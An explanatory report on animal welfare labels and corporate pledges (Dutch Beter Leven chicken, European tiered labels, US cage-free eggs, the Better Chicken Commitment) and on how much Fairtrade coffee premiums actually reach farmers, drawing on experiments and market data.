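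The switch to labelled chicken ran slightly late. Wakker Dier checked 16 chains around the deadline of 1 January 2024 and found that unlabelled chicken still made up a considerable part of the range at Aldi, Boni, Nettorama and Vomar. Schotman reports in *Aldi, Nettorama, Boni en Vomar nog niet volledig over op sterkip* that Aldi promised to finish by early February.

### What changed for farmers and birds

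Only 126 Dutch farms had one-star certificates when the big chains announced the change, according to Pluimveeweb's *Meer concepten en minder reguliere kuikens*. To persuade farmers to convert, the slaughterhouses that supply the supermarkets offered five-year contracts, which usually guarantee an income or a margin over the cost of feed. In 2017 a one-star farmer earned about €71,000 per full-time worker, compared with €67,000 on a conventional farm. Farmers still carry some risk, because the covered run takes five to ten years to pay for itself and the contract may end first.

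Some farmers nevertheless resented the change. Pluimveeweb's *Vooral supermarkten worden beter van omschakeling naar Beter Leven kip* describes one who was not consulted and learned by email that Albert Heijn had arranged an exclusive partnership with 200 farms. It also reports the accusation that supermarkets and slaughterhouses use welfare rules to gain control over farmers. The European Commission's *Study on Animal Welfare Labelling* (2022) offers some support for this accusation at the European level. According to Niemi and colleagues' summary of the study, retailers took the largest extra margin on higher-welfare products and farmers the smallest.

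Bos and colleagues describe a study that scored at least 1,889 flocks under each of the three systems on eight welfare indicators. One-star flocks did best on average, although the best conventional flocks beat the worst one-star flocks. Part of the one-star advantage came from two indicators, space and enrichment, that the label itself requires. The systems overlapped more when the researchers used only the five measures taken from the birds, such as foot sores and deaths. Van Horne argued in 2021 that the one-star system's run and extra space add little welfare for their cost, compared with a slower-growing bird in a less spacious shed.

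The supermarkets had already dropped fast-growing breeds by 2017, mostly without the label, so that change has to be separated from the label's additional effect. The switch to the label between 2021 and 2024 added more space, a covered run and usually a few more days of life. Ryba multiplies 55 per cent of all the chickens slaughtered in the Netherlands by an estimated 96 fewer hours of pain per bird, which gives 27 billion hours a year. This calculation credits the label with the earlier change of breed and applies the label's share of Dutch sales to a slaughter total that includes exports.

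Exports are the largest gap in the scheme. The Netherlands exports more than half of the chicken it produces, and the supermarkets' rule does not cover that meat. Nor does it cover the chicken in processed foods, restaurants, canteens and butchers' shops. About half of the chicks on Dutch farms are still fast-growing.

### Tiered labels in other countries

Several other European countries have a tiered label for chicken. Ryba compared the share of chicken in each country that carries a grade requiring slower growth, using figures mostly from 2022 to 2024.

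| Label | Who owns it | Share from slower-growing birds | Extra price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beter Leven, Netherlands | Animal charity | 55–60% | 27% |
| Bedre Dyrevelfærd, Denmark | Government | about 25% | 65% |
| Étiquette Bien-être Animal, France | Charities, retailers and producers | 12–15% | no reliable figure |
| Haltungsform, Germany | Company tied to retailers and industry | about 10% (2022) | 110% |
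| Red Tractor free range, Britain | Industry | about 3.5% | 48% |

These numbers are rough. Except for the Dutch one, the prices are indicative supermarket offers from July 2024. The German price is for breast fillets, and the British one is for Red Tractor's "Enhanced Welfare" grade, whose market share nobody has published. The shares are also measured differently. The German figure covers poultry meat in eight supermarket chains, and on that basis the Dutch share of fresh chicken would be close to 100 per cent.

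The Danish figure, like RSPCA Assured's, counts birds alive at one time. Danish rules require certified birds to grow at least 25 per cent slower than a standard breed, so they take about a third longer to reach the same weight. If a quarter of the birds alive are certified, only about a fifth of those slaughtered are.

### Survey choices and real purchases

An experiment in Germany suggests that adding tiers to a welfare label could by itself greatly increase demand for labelled meat. Weinrich and Spiller offered people in an online panel a choice of meat. When the only alternative to the conventional product carried a single welfare mark, 30 per cent chose the marked product. When the label had five levels, 76 per cent chose a product at one of them. Faunalytics' *Multi-Level Labeling In Ethical Food Marketing* reports that the sample was 1,538 people and that the tiered label would nearly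 double the improvement in animal welfare.

Some of the jump comes from the design, because more of the options carried a label in the second case. Someone choosing at random would pick a labelled product half the time in the first case and five times out of six in the second. The respondents also spent no money. German shops have had a real tiered label for years, and in 2022 its two upper grades made up about 10 per cent of poultry sales in the chains surveyed.

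Respondents in ACM's research said they would pay almost €12 a kilogram extra for one-star fillet. In 2014 the shops charged only about €2.60 extra, yet Beter Leven and organic chicken together had just 11 per cent of supermarket sales. ACM concluded that sellers were failing to explain the label. It seems at least as likely that people say they will pay more in surveys than they do in shops. Ryba, however, cites a review in which studies of real purchases found a higher willingness to pay for animal welfare than surveys did. There is also a little evidence from sales data. The Danish chain Coop reported that sales of products with its own tiered label rose 5 per cent, more than the market but far less than in the German experiment.

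### Why the Dutch share is so high

Ryba considers a label's appearance very important and recommends traffic-light colours and simple grades. By that standard the German and French labels are the best, but they have only 10 to 15 per cent of their markets. Ryba blames poor design for the failure of another German label, Für Mehr Tierschutz, which has two grades and, like Beter Leven, uses stars.

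The grade at which slower growth becomes compulsory matters more. Most producers choose the lowest grade that buyers will accept. About two thirds of Denmark's certified chickens are in the bottom grade, and 90 per cent of the German poultry meat was in a grade that allows fast growth. In the Netherlands and Denmark even the lowest grade requires slower-growing birds, so all the chickens under the label count. But a high minimum does not attract producers. Für Mehr Tierschutz also requires slower growth at both its grades, and only 143 chicken farms held it in July 2024.

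Market share follows the price premium only loosely. The Dutch premium is the smallest and the German one the largest, but Britain has a smaller premium than Denmark and a far lower share. Retailers also have considerable freedom to set the premium. One-star chicken cost Dutch farmers 37 cents more per kilogram of live bird. Even if a kilogram of fillet took five kilograms of live chicken and carried the entire extra cost, it would cost only about €1.80 more. German shops charged about €11 more for fillet from slower-growing chickens, and slaughter and packing can hardly account for the rest of the difference. High uptake may also lower the premium, because the large Dutch orders made it worthwhile for breeding companies to improve the slower-growing breeds.

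Industry ownership probably limits a label's success. Red Tractor belongs to the British food industry, whose poultry producers have repeatedly objected to slower-growing breeds. Ryba finds Red Tractor's higher grades poorly designed and barely promoted. Charity ownership doesn't guarantee success, though, since animal charities also run Für Mehr Tierschutz and RSPCA Assured, which have been less successful than Beter Leven.

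The Netherlands is the only one of the five countries where every large supermarket chain withdrew the cheaper fresh chicken. After that, the label's share no longer depended on how many shoppers looked for it. Campaigners had targeted the chains by name for years, the chains could see their rivals making the same move, and their own standards already went part of the way. One country is not enough to tell which of these factors was decisive. Belgium may provide a second case, since by 2023 most of its supermarkets were moving to slower-growing chicken under a new label of their own. They were following the European version of the Better Chicken Commitment, which requires less than one Beter Leven star.

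## Company pledges on cage-free eggs and slower-growing chickens

Dutch supermarkets that gave up cheaper chicken could require a well-known label in its place. American campaigners had no such label for eggs, so they asked food companies to promise publicly to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. On paper, such a pledge is weaker than a certification scheme, because the company writes it, no outside body can take a mark away if the company breaks it, and the public often learns about progress only when the company chooses to report it. Yet the cage-free share of American laying hens rose from about 10 per cent in 2012 to about 48 per cent in mid-2026. A similar pledge on meat chickens has achieved less, and in February 2026 eight British restaurant businesses abandoned it together.

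### Welfare claims on American packages

American meat and egg packages carry phrases such as "free-range", "humanely raised" and "Certified Humane", which sound alike but mean very different things. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates the word "organic" strictly but does not define "humanely raised", so each company supplies its own definition, which often describes standard factory farming, according to Faunalytics' *The Role Of Humanewashing In Grocery Stores*. Certified Humane is a certification scheme for which a non-profit organisation sets standards on matters such as space and antibiotics.

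Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, built eight online grocery shops in 2024 and randomly assigned 2,897 American shoppers to them. Each shopper had an imaginary $25 to spend on dinner. Every shop sold Certified Humane products. Half the shops also sold products marked "humanely raised", half also sold products with no welfare claim, and in half the certified products cost 25 per cent more than the others. This design can test whether an unverified phrase takes sales from a verified one, and whether the answer depends on price. Participants also answered questions about what the two phrases meant. Faunalytics says that shoppers struggle to tell meaningful welfare labels from meaningless ones, and it wants deceptive claims banned. Because the money was imaginary, the experiment is a weak guide to what people will pay, but this matters less for what they understand. If shoppers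 cannot tell the phrases apart, farms that pay for inspections have to compete with farms that make similar claims without being inspected.

In January 2010, specialty eggs, including cage-free, made up 3.8 per cent of the American shell egg market, according to Bovay and Sumner (2013). They also cite supermarket data in which cage-free white eggs cost $1 a dozen, or 56 per cent, more than ordinary ones.

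### Voting against cages and buying caged eggs

In 2008, 63 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 2, which banned small cages for laying hens. At the time, 90 to 95 per cent of the eggs Californians bought came from small cages, according to Lusk's *Why don't people vote like they shop?*. Ten years later, 63 per cent approved Proposition 12, which from 2022 banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, including eggs from farms in other states.

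Economists call this mismatch the vote–buy gap, which is the share of people who vote for a standard minus the share who buy products that meet it. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, estimate that 15 per cent of the eggs sold in California in 2018 were cage-free, and that the gap averaged 47 percentage points across voting precincts. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, also uses Nielsen's retail sales data but says that 25 per cent of consumers were buying cage-free eggs, which still leaves a gap of 38 points.

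*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the gap could arise because many people who vote for a ban never buy eggs. Using real food and real money, participants chose between a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted, in groups of about five or about fifty, on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group. If the ban passed, everyone chose again from what was left. In the control condition, about 80 per cent of those who had picked the cheaper cookie voted to ban it. Non-buyers cannot explain this result, because each vote could be matched to the same person's purchase.

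One explanation is that shoppers think they are already buying cage-free eggs. Lusk, in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, reports some support for this from an experiment where the experimenters told one group clearly which eggs were in each cookie. But even in that group, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 points higher than the share buying cage-free cookies.

Another explanation is free-riding. Suppose a shopper would pay 10 cents to keep one dozen eggs from being produced in cages, and cage-free eggs cost $1.37 a dozen more, the average difference that Vukina and colleagues found. She will buy the caged eggs, because switching would affect only her own dozen. A ban would cost her the same $1.37 but would change everyone else's eggs too. If it makes at least 13 other shoppers switch a dozen each, it is worth at least $1.40 to her, so she has reason to vote for it. In a state of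 40 million people, the same is true of almost anyone who cares about hens at all.

Vukina and colleagues tested this model on 18,837 precincts and found a wider gap where the price difference was larger, as the model predicts. This is weak support, because any theory in which shoppers dislike paying more also predicts that a large price difference will reduce cage-free sales and so widen the gap. A better test is whether the gap grows with the number of people a vote affects, which a single statewide ballot cannot show. In the cookie experiment, the gap was instead larger in the small groups. But fifty people's cookies contain too few eggs to matter much to hens, so the laboratory may be a poor place to look for the effect.

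Woolley estimates that the median shopper would pay only 11 cents extra for a dozen cage-free eggs, while the median voter valued Proposition 12 at about $20 a year, $17 of it for the change in how all the hens were kept. The method counts any value that private purchases cannot explain as concern for the hens, including the good feeling someone might get from voting yes. One result suggests that voters did weigh the cost, since fewer people voted for the ban where prices made it more expensive for reasons unrelated to local demand. Without a statistical correction, however, cost seems to make no difference.

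Lusk and colleagues were left with the possibility that people simply have different preferences in the two roles, and are more selfish as shoppers than as citizens. All three explanations could be partly true, and all three suggest that sales of labelled eggs understate how many people would accept a rule that applied to everyone.

A company pledge acts as such a rule for that company's customers. When a restaurant chain buys only cage-free eggs, no customer has to pick them out, and the cost is spread over everyone who orders breakfast. Some customers may leave, however. In the cookie experiment, between 22 and 43 per cent of people who had bought a cookie bought none after the ban, depending on the condition. People can give up a cookie more easily than eggs, so a whole state or a supermarket should lose a smaller share of buyers.

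### From 10 per cent of hens to 48 per cent

The figures below come from USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026) and show the flock at the end of each year, except in the last two rows.

| Date | Cage-free hens (millions) | Caged hens (millions) | Cage-free share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 28.3 | 265.5 | 9.6% |
| 2013 | 29.6 | 276.4 | 9.7% |
| 2014 | 33.2 | 281.6 | 10.5% |
| 2015 | 37.3 | 256.1 | 12.7% |
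| 2016 | 42.9 | 276.1 | 13.4% |
| 2017 | 52.4 | 275.1 | 16.0% |
| 2018 | 59.9 | 276.1 | 17.8% |
| 2019 | 79.7 | 261.0 | 23.4% |
| 2020 | 91.7 | 235.5 | 28.0% |
| 2021 | 111.1 | 219.4 | 33.6% |
| 2022 | 106.0 | 211.7 | 33.4% |
| 2023 | 123.9 | 197.7 | 38.5% |
| 2024 | 120.2 | 190.7 | 38.7% |
| 2025 | 140.5 | 166.0 | 45.8% |
| March 2026 | 146.4 | 169.4 | 46.4% |
| July 2026 | 148.8 | about 163 | about 48% |

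The July row combines a monthly count of cage-free hens from USDA (2026) with the total of 312 million in USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026). The Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* also gives a figure of 48 per cent, but for May.

Bird flu has raised the cage-free share a little, because farmers have lost a larger proportion of their caged hens to it. In the first three months of 2026 they lost 7.8 per cent of their caged hens and 1.8 per cent of their non-organic cage-free hens to outbreaks. Adding those birds back would lower the March share from 46.4 to about 45 per cent. Most of the rise is real growth, with about 120 million more cage-free hens than in 2012 and about 100 million fewer caged ones. But in March 2026 about seven in ten cage-free hens lived in non-organic barns or aviaries, and fewer than one in ten lived on non-organic pasture.

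### Pledges, laws and missed deadlines

Many national chains made their pledges around 2016, with deadlines in 2025 or 2026. The Humane League (2026), an animal charity that campaigns for such pledges, says that companies have fulfilled 92 per cent of the pledges due by 2024. People cite records like this to argue that similar campaigns would work on AI companies. However, the figure comes from the campaigners, counts pledges rather than eggs, and leaves out pledges due in 2025 and 2026.

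Some companies have missed or backed away from those later deadlines. Hershey, Danone and Campbell's have reached 100 per cent cage-free eggs, but Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods missed their 2025 deadlines and removed their policies, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026). The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A promised in 2016 to use only cage-free eggs by 2026. Fox News reports in *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge* that the company now calls this "uncertain" and blames bird flu and "industry dynamics". Bird flu is a weak excuse, since it has mostly killed caged hens, and McDonald's and Starbucks had both reached 100 per cent by 2024, according to Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026*.

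State laws account for part of the growth. Poultry Times lists ten states with cage-free laws, including California, Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington. According to Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*, USDA economists forecast that sales bans would affect nearly 25 per cent of Americans by 2026. They also forecast that 17 per cent of egg farms would have to meet housing rules by then, up from about 3 per cent in 2021.

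These forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise came from state sales bans. If every egg eaten in the states with bans is cage-free, and people everywhere eat about the same number of eggs, then about 31 per cent of the eggs eaten in the other states must also be cage-free for the national share to reach 48 per cent. If the ban states had also reached 31 per cent without their laws, the national share would have risen by 21 points since 2012 instead of 38. On this estimate, the bans account directly for a little under half of the rise, and pledges and shoppers' own choices account for the rest.

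It is uncertain how much of the growth came from laws and how much from pledges, because each affects the other. A farm that removes its cages to sell in California can also sell elsewhere, and a national chain may find it easier to apply one rule to all its restaurants. Pledges may also have helped the laws pass, since a ban is easier to pass when large buyers have already accepted its terms. The timing suggests that pledges had some effect of their own. The cage-free share rose from 12.7 to 17.8 per cent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, and California passed Proposition 12 only in the last two months of that period. The faster growth from 2019 could reflect either cause, because farmers had to build before the law took effect and the companies' deadlines were approaching.

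Cage-free eggs have also spread well beyond supermarkets. About a third of American table eggs go to processors, who sell them in liquid, frozen or dried form, and in March 2026, 49 per cent of these were cage-free. Some of these eggs may be surplus that shops did not want, but the American market still differs clearly from Australia's, where most hens were in bare cages even when supermarkets sold large numbers of free-range eggs.

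In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to California's Proposition 12, which covers pigs as well as hens. In July 2025 the US Justice Department sued California, arguing that federal egg inspection law overrides the state's hen housing rules. If courts agreed, bans in other states would also be at risk. Company pledges do not depend on the outcome, but some companies might find their pledges easier to drop if the laws were struck down.

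### The Better Chicken Commitment

In 2017 animal welfare groups launched the Better Chicken Commitment in Britain, modelled on their successful egg campaigns. Companies that sign it promise that their chicken will come from slower-growing breeds, kept in sheds with natural light, objects to keep the birds busy and no more than 30 kilograms of bird per square metre. They also promise to use slaughterhouses that stun birds with gas, and to have an outside auditor check compliance. The deadline was 2026.

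More than 410 companies have signed the chicken welfare pledge in Europe. Compassion in World Farming, one of the charities behind it, tracks the 107 signatories that could affect the most birds, and Ethical Marketing News' *ChickenTrack 2025 Shows Steady Progress on Broiler Welfare* gives its results from March 2026. Only 76 of the 107 had reported their progress. Thirty-six companies reported that less than 10 per cent of their chicken met the breed requirement, including 17 that reported none, while nine reported at least 50 per cent. The supermarket Waitrose went from 14 to 100 per cent compliance in one year.

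Signatories have made more progress on space. British companies in the report averaged 68 per cent compliance with the space rule, up from 38 per cent a year earlier, and eight of the 12 major supermarkets now apply it to their fresh chicken. The Humane League UK compares British chicken farming more widely in Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates (2026), *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*.

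| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower-growing breeds | 4–5% of birds | about 10% |
| Usual limit on crowding | 38 kg per square metre (about 95% of production) | 30 kg per square metre (about 80%) |
| Natural light and enrichment | very few birds | about 95% |
| Chickens killed each year | about 1 billion | over 1.2 billion |

The charity thinks these improvements would probably not have happened without its campaigns, but there is no similar country without campaigns to test this against. Its own figures imply that the number of fast-growing chickens killed each year rose from about 955 million to about 1.08 billion, because growth in chicken consumption outweighed the switch to slower-growing breeds. By other estimates, slower-growing birds make up only about 5 per cent of British production, which would make the rise larger.

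### Why the restaurant chains left

In February 2026 eight businesses that own or franchise 18 brands, including KFC, Nando's, Burger King, Wagamama and Pizza Hut, withdrew from the commitment and formed the Sustainable Chicken Forum. KFC had signed in 2019, Nando's in 2020 and Burger King in 2021, according to The Ecologist's *Food brands break Frankenchickens promise*. KFC had dropped the promise on breed in 2024, and by 2026 only 0.7 per cent of its chicken in Britain and Ireland came from slower-growing breeds.

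The companies object to the breed rule but say they will keep improving welfare in other ways. Their trade body, UKHospitality, explains the objections in *Hospitality industry launches sustainable chicken forum to drive welfare and sustainability progress*. The forum says that slower-growing birds produce 24.4 per cent more greenhouse gas and need 34.5 per cent more water, which makes it harder for companies to meet their climate targets. It also says that a switch across Europe could cut poultry production by up to 44 per cent. Planners often reject applications for the larger farms that would make up the difference, while demand for chicken is at a record high.

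The emissions figures come from a report by the consultancy ADAS for the European poultry industry. Researchers at Wageningen found that the whole commitment would raise the carbon footprint by less, 6 per cent at the farm and 11 per cent after processing, according to Herbivore Club's *"Better Chicken" Is Not Justice For Chickens* (2026). The extra emissions seem real, but they may be less than half what the companies claim. The 44 per cent also appears to include the effect of giving birds more space, since it comes from a study of the whole commitment. Most British producers have already made that change and the forum accepts it, so a change of breed alone should reduce British production by much less.

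The shortage of suitable birds is a stronger argument. KFC buys about 4 per cent of Britain's chicken, according to Eastern Eye's *KFC, Burger King and Nando's drop better chicken sourcing plans*. If slower-growing breeds make up only 5 per cent of production, KFC alone would need four fifths of them. In Poultry News, the chain said the infrastructure did not exist at the scale it needed. But KFC had seven years between signing and the deadline, and farmers have no reason to raise birds that nobody has ordered. Dutch supermarkets also started with few certified farms, and their suppliers recruited more by offering five-year contracts. The forum's members promise research, reporting and lobbying on planning rules, but have set no target for buying slower-growing birds.

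Campaigners say the companies left to protect their profits. The RSPCA argues in *Fast food giants can't chicken out of their animal welfare commitments* (2026) that extra space and daylight mean little to a bird too unhealthy to use them. Compassion in World Farming calls the claims about the environment and food safety "unfounded", according to FarmingUK's *Fast-growing breed row erupts after firms quit Better Chicken Commitment*. That goes too far, since its own programme, Compassion in Food Business, accepts that the change typically raises production costs and that the environmental impact needs reducing. The programme's *Mitigating economic and environmental impacts is critical to delivering better welfare* (2024) cites the Norwegian producer Norsk Kylling, which completed the change without a corresponding rise in costs or environmental impact. One producer's success shows that the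 change is possible, but not what it would cost a typical British farm.

### Why eggs moved further than chicken

In the last week of March 2026, American supermarkets advertised cage-free eggs at $1.80 a dozen and caged eggs at $1.28, a premium of 41 per cent, down from 78 per cent a week earlier. The Wageningen study found that the Better Chicken Commitment raises farm costs by about 19 per cent. Advertised prices and farm costs are different measures, but these figures give no sign that the chicken commitment is the more expensive change in percentage terms.

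What the buyer sells probably matters more. Eggs are a minor ingredient for Hershey or Campbell's, and 52 cents a dozen is about 4 cents an egg. For KFC, Nando's, Popeyes and Wingstop, chicken is the main product, so a 19 per cent rise in its cost affects almost everything on the menu. This doesn't explain every case, because Wagamama and Pizza Hut left even though they sell plenty of other food, while M&S, Waitrose, Pret and Greggs have stayed.

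Companies also faced less pressure over chicken than over eggs. No British law requires slower-growing breeds, and the government only supports "voluntary efforts" to move away from fast-growing ones. People can easily picture a cage and object to it, but a fast-growing chicken looks much like any other. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates concede that their charity relied too heavily on its experience with eggs and overestimated how quickly promises on breed would lead to change. In the charity's January survey of 754 people, most said chicken welfare mattered to them, but far fewer knew about fast-growing breeds or considered them when shopping. The charity now plans to make the issue better known before it expects companies to act.

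Leaving together also made it safer for companies to leave. Campaigners had pushed the Dutch supermarkets by naming the few chains that had not yet committed. When 18 British brands withdrew at once, none was alone, and they had a forum that gave them a shared explanation. The RSPCA, Compassion in World Farming and The Humane League UK responded with an open letter asking all eight businesses to rejoin, The Grocer reported. Compassion in World Farming has since singled out one of them, Nando's, by asking supporters to email its chief executive.

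## Fairtrade coffee: what shoppers pay and what farmers receive

Fairtrade coffee is priced higher so that poor farmers can earn more, whereas slower-growing chickens are priced higher because they cost more to raise. Researchers can therefore judge Fairtrade by tracing the money from shops to farms. They have found that shoppers respond to the label and that some will pay extra for it. But farmers gain much less than the rules suggest, because they certify several times more coffee than buyers want on Fairtrade terms.

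### How the scheme pays farmers

Fairtrade International, the association that owns the Fairtrade mark, sets two payments. Buyers of Fairtrade coffee must pay at least the Minimum Price, even when the market price is lower. They also pay the Premium, a fixed sum on top that goes to the farmers' cooperative, whose members vote on how to spend it. The Premium is separate from any extra amount that shoppers pay for the finished coffee.

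The Fairtrade minimum price for washed Arabica, which makes up more than 80 per cent of Fairtrade coffee, rose from $1.80 to $2.00 a pound for contracts signed from 1 December 2026, according to Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade Minimum Price for Coffee* (2026). Buyers also pay a Premium of 20 cents a pound, and a further 40 cents for organic coffee. If the market price is $1.50, a buyer of non-organic Fairtrade coffee pays $2.20. If it is $2.80, the buyer pays $3.00 and the minimum makes no difference. As of July 2026 the New York price had not fallen below $2.00 since March 2024, according to Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade coffee price review brief* (2026), so in that period farmers gained only the Premium.

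Coffee cooperatives earned €57.6 million in Premium in 2024, according to Fairtrade International's *Monitoring the scope and benefits of Fairtrade* (2026). That is about €85 for each of their 678,897 farmers, but most of it does not reach them as cash. Across all Fairtrade products, small farmers' organisations spent 16 per cent of their Premium on payments to members and their families, and 28 per cent on staff and administration.

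Only small family farmers who belong to democratically run cooperatives can join the coffee scheme. Cooperatives have paid the whole cost of their yearly inspections since 2004, according to *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2015). A certified cooperative can offer its entire crop on Fairtrade terms, but buyers do not have to accept.

### How much coffee carries the label

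Cooperatives sold 142,413 tonnes of coffee as Fairtrade in 2024. Fairtrade International (2026) puts this at about 2 per cent of the world's coffee, and says its members are about 5 per cent of the world's small coffee farmers. The 2 per cent matches Fairtrade's share of exports, calculated from the trade figures in Luna and Trottier-Michaud (2026), in *Coffee and Sustainability*. Fairtrade's share of all coffee grown, including coffee drunk in the countries that produce it, is about 1.3 per cent.

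The label does better in some of the countries that buy the coffee. In Germany it had 5.3 per cent of the coffee market in 2024, according to yumda's *Sales of Fairtrade products rise to 2.9 billion euros*. It also had 16 per cent of the market for bananas, just under 21 per cent for cocoa and 44.5 per cent for roses, so German attitudes to Fairtrade cannot explain its low coffee share. In the United States, Fair Trade coffee had just over 3 per cent of the retail coffee market in about 2009 and close to 20 per cent of the specialty coffee market, according to figures cited in Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira's *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*.

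### The experiment in 26 grocery stores

In 2008 and 2009, Hainmueller and colleagues tested the American label in 26 stores of a large grocery chain in New England. They chose the chain's two best-selling certified coffees, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, which customers scooped from bins. Neither cost more than similar uncertified coffee, and few shoppers would have noticed that they were certified.

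The researchers sorted the stores into similar pairs. In one randomly chosen store of each pair, they put a Fair Trade label on the two bins. In the other, they used a label of the same size and colour that gave only the supplier's brand name. After four weeks, the stores swapped labels for another four. The researchers included the brand label because any new label might attract attention.

Combined sales of the two coffees were about 10 per cent higher with the Fair Trade label. Sales of the blend rose by about 13 per cent and those of the French roast by about 8 per cent, although the French roast figure is less certain. Some of the increase came from other coffees, since sales of a darker French roast without the label fell by about 9 per cent.

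A second experiment tested whether shoppers would pay more. All the stores now displayed a Fair Trade label, and for four weeks each store charged an extra dollar a pound for both coffees, under the message "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" At the higher price, sales of the French roast held steady, with an estimated rise of 2 per cent, but sales of the blend fell by 30 per cent. Many of the blend's buyers probably switched to a Colombian coffee, the only one still priced at $10.99.

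The French roast result is striking because shoppers in these stores were normally very sensitive to price. Judging by past promotions, an 8 per cent price rise would have cut French roast sales by about a third, but the experiment's margin of error allows for a drop of at most about an eighth. The comparison is imperfect because it uses the response to price cuts to predict the response to a price rise.

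Hainmueller and colleagues conclude that the two coffees attracted different kinds of customers, and that those willing to pay more were the larger group, since the French roast sold nearly twice as much as the blend. Price ranking may also have played a part. The extra dollar moved the French roast from an average price to one of the highest, but it meant the blend was no longer among the cheapest, and people who always buy the cheapest coffee would have stopped buying it for that reason alone.

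These stores were also a favourable place to test the label. The chain was known for high prices and support for social causes, and 90 per cent of the shoppers surveyed there could say what the label meant. In national surveys from the same period, 23 to 39 per cent of Americans recognised it. But the experiment took place during a deep recession, when shoppers were probably more careful with money than usual.

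Surveys suggest that shoppers would pay much more. Hainmueller and colleagues cite one from 2006 in which over 75 per cent of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more a pound for Fair Trade coffee. More than half said they would pay at least an extra dollar, when a dollar was about a third of the average price. In the stores, a 9 per cent price rise cut the blend's sales by 30 per cent. As with the vote–buy gap for eggs, people's stated support poorly predicted what they bought.

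The Premium was then 10 cents a pound, and the farmers' cooperative was due the same amount whether the store charged $11.99 or $12.99. Farmers benefit when a shop sells more Fairtrade coffee, but not from a higher shelf price alone. Sales of all Fairtrade products in the United States exceeded $1 billion in the year to March 2025, and farming organisations earned about $9 million in Premium from American brands in 2024, according to Comunicaffe's *Fairtrade businesses lead sustainability push into 2026, says Fairtrade America* (2026). That is less than 1 per cent of what shoppers spent, not counting any gain to farmers from minimum prices.

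Because the sums are small, roasters can also often absorb the cost. Most of the largest American retailers charged the same for Fair Trade coffee as for other comparable coffee. The cost becomes serious for roasters only when the market price falls far below the minimum, which is also when farmers most need the sales.

### Why open entry uses up the gain

Suppose that buyers want a million pounds of Fairtrade coffee a year. The market price is $1.70 and the Minimum Price is $2.00, so with the 20-cent Premium they pay 50 cents a pound more than they would for ordinary coffee. Each cooperative grows 100,000 pounds, and certification costs it 5 cents for every pound it grows. If ten cooperatives join, they sell their whole crop as Fairtrade and each gains $45,000. Other cooperatives hear about this and join too, but buyers still want only a million pounds.

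| Certified cooperatives | Share of crop sold as Fairtrade | Extra income per pound grown | Gain after certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 50 cents | 45 cents |
| 20 | 50% | 25 cents | 20 cents |
| 50 | 20% | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| 100 | 10% | 5 cents | 0 |

Buyers pay $500,000 extra in every row. Once there are 100 cooperatives, they together spend $500,000 a year on certification, which uses up the extra money and leaves farmers no better off than without the scheme. If demand then doubles, each cooperative gains 5 cents a pound, but that gain disappears once another hundred join. If the market price rises above $2.00, the extra income drops to 2 cents a pound and every cooperative loses 3 cents a pound after paying for certification.

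De Janvry and colleagues write the gain per pound of certified coffee as *s* × (*d* + max(0, *m* − *p*)) − *c*, where *s* is the share of the crop sold as Fairtrade, *d* the Premium, *m* the Minimum Price, *p* the market price and *c* the cost of certification. Nobody limits how many cooperatives may join, and certifiers earn a fee for each one they certify. Cooperatives therefore keep joining, which lowers *s* until the expected gain is zero. Because they expect the market price to crash again, they stay certified through years when certification loses them money.

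The evidence comes from the sales records of an association of about 100 Guatemalan cooperatives, from 1997 to 2009. All its coffee was certified, but it never sold more than 28 per cent as Fairtrade in a year. To measure what the label added to the price, the researchers compared the two parts of batches that the association had sold partly as Fairtrade and partly as ordinary coffee. Both parts were of the same quality, so the difference in price came from the label.

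During the price crash of 2001–03, Fairtrade buyers paid about 60 cents a pound more than the market price of 61 cents. But the share of the association's coffee sold as Fairtrade fell to as little as 13 per cent in those years, so the extra came to only about 10 cents for each pound its cooperatives supplied. Over all 13 years, the extra averaged 4.4 cents a pound. Certification cost roughly 3 cents a pound. After subtracting that cost for the years when cooperatives had to pay it, the researchers estimated an average gain of 2.5 cents a pound, with an average loss of 1.2 cents between 2005 and 2009. The gain was worth $20 to $50 a year to a typical grower, who sold about $500 worth of coffee.

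The minimum price also gave the association little protection from price swings. The standard deviation of its prices was 32.0 cents. It would have been 32.4 cents without Fairtrade, and 14.3 cents if every pound had sold on Fairtrade terms.

The study covers one association, which is a narrow base for a claim about the whole scheme, but that association's average Fairtrade share of 22 per cent was close to the few worldwide estimates available. In 2024 Fairtrade cooperatives produced 525,547 tonnes of coffee and still sold only 27 per cent of it as Fairtrade. At that share, a Premium of 20 cents per pound sold as Fairtrade comes to about 5 cents per pound grown, before certification costs. The study also leaves out benefits other than price, such as credit before the harvest and contracts that last at least a year.

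Some cooperatives leave Fairtrade when the market price is high. De Janvry and colleagues surveyed Guatemala's coffee cooperatives in 2011 and found that some had dropped their certificates since 2006, all of them mainly because of the cost. Luna and Trottier-Michaud report that Fairtrade's certified volume shrank by 8.5 per cent a year between 2019 and 2023. Coffee prices rose sharply in that period, so the decline fits this pattern, but it could have other causes.

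Stricter entry rules could protect members' gains, but they would shut out other farmers who are just as poor. De Janvry and colleagues doubt that any label can avoid this problem for long, and suggest that consumers who want to help might do better to support organisations that give to farmers directly.

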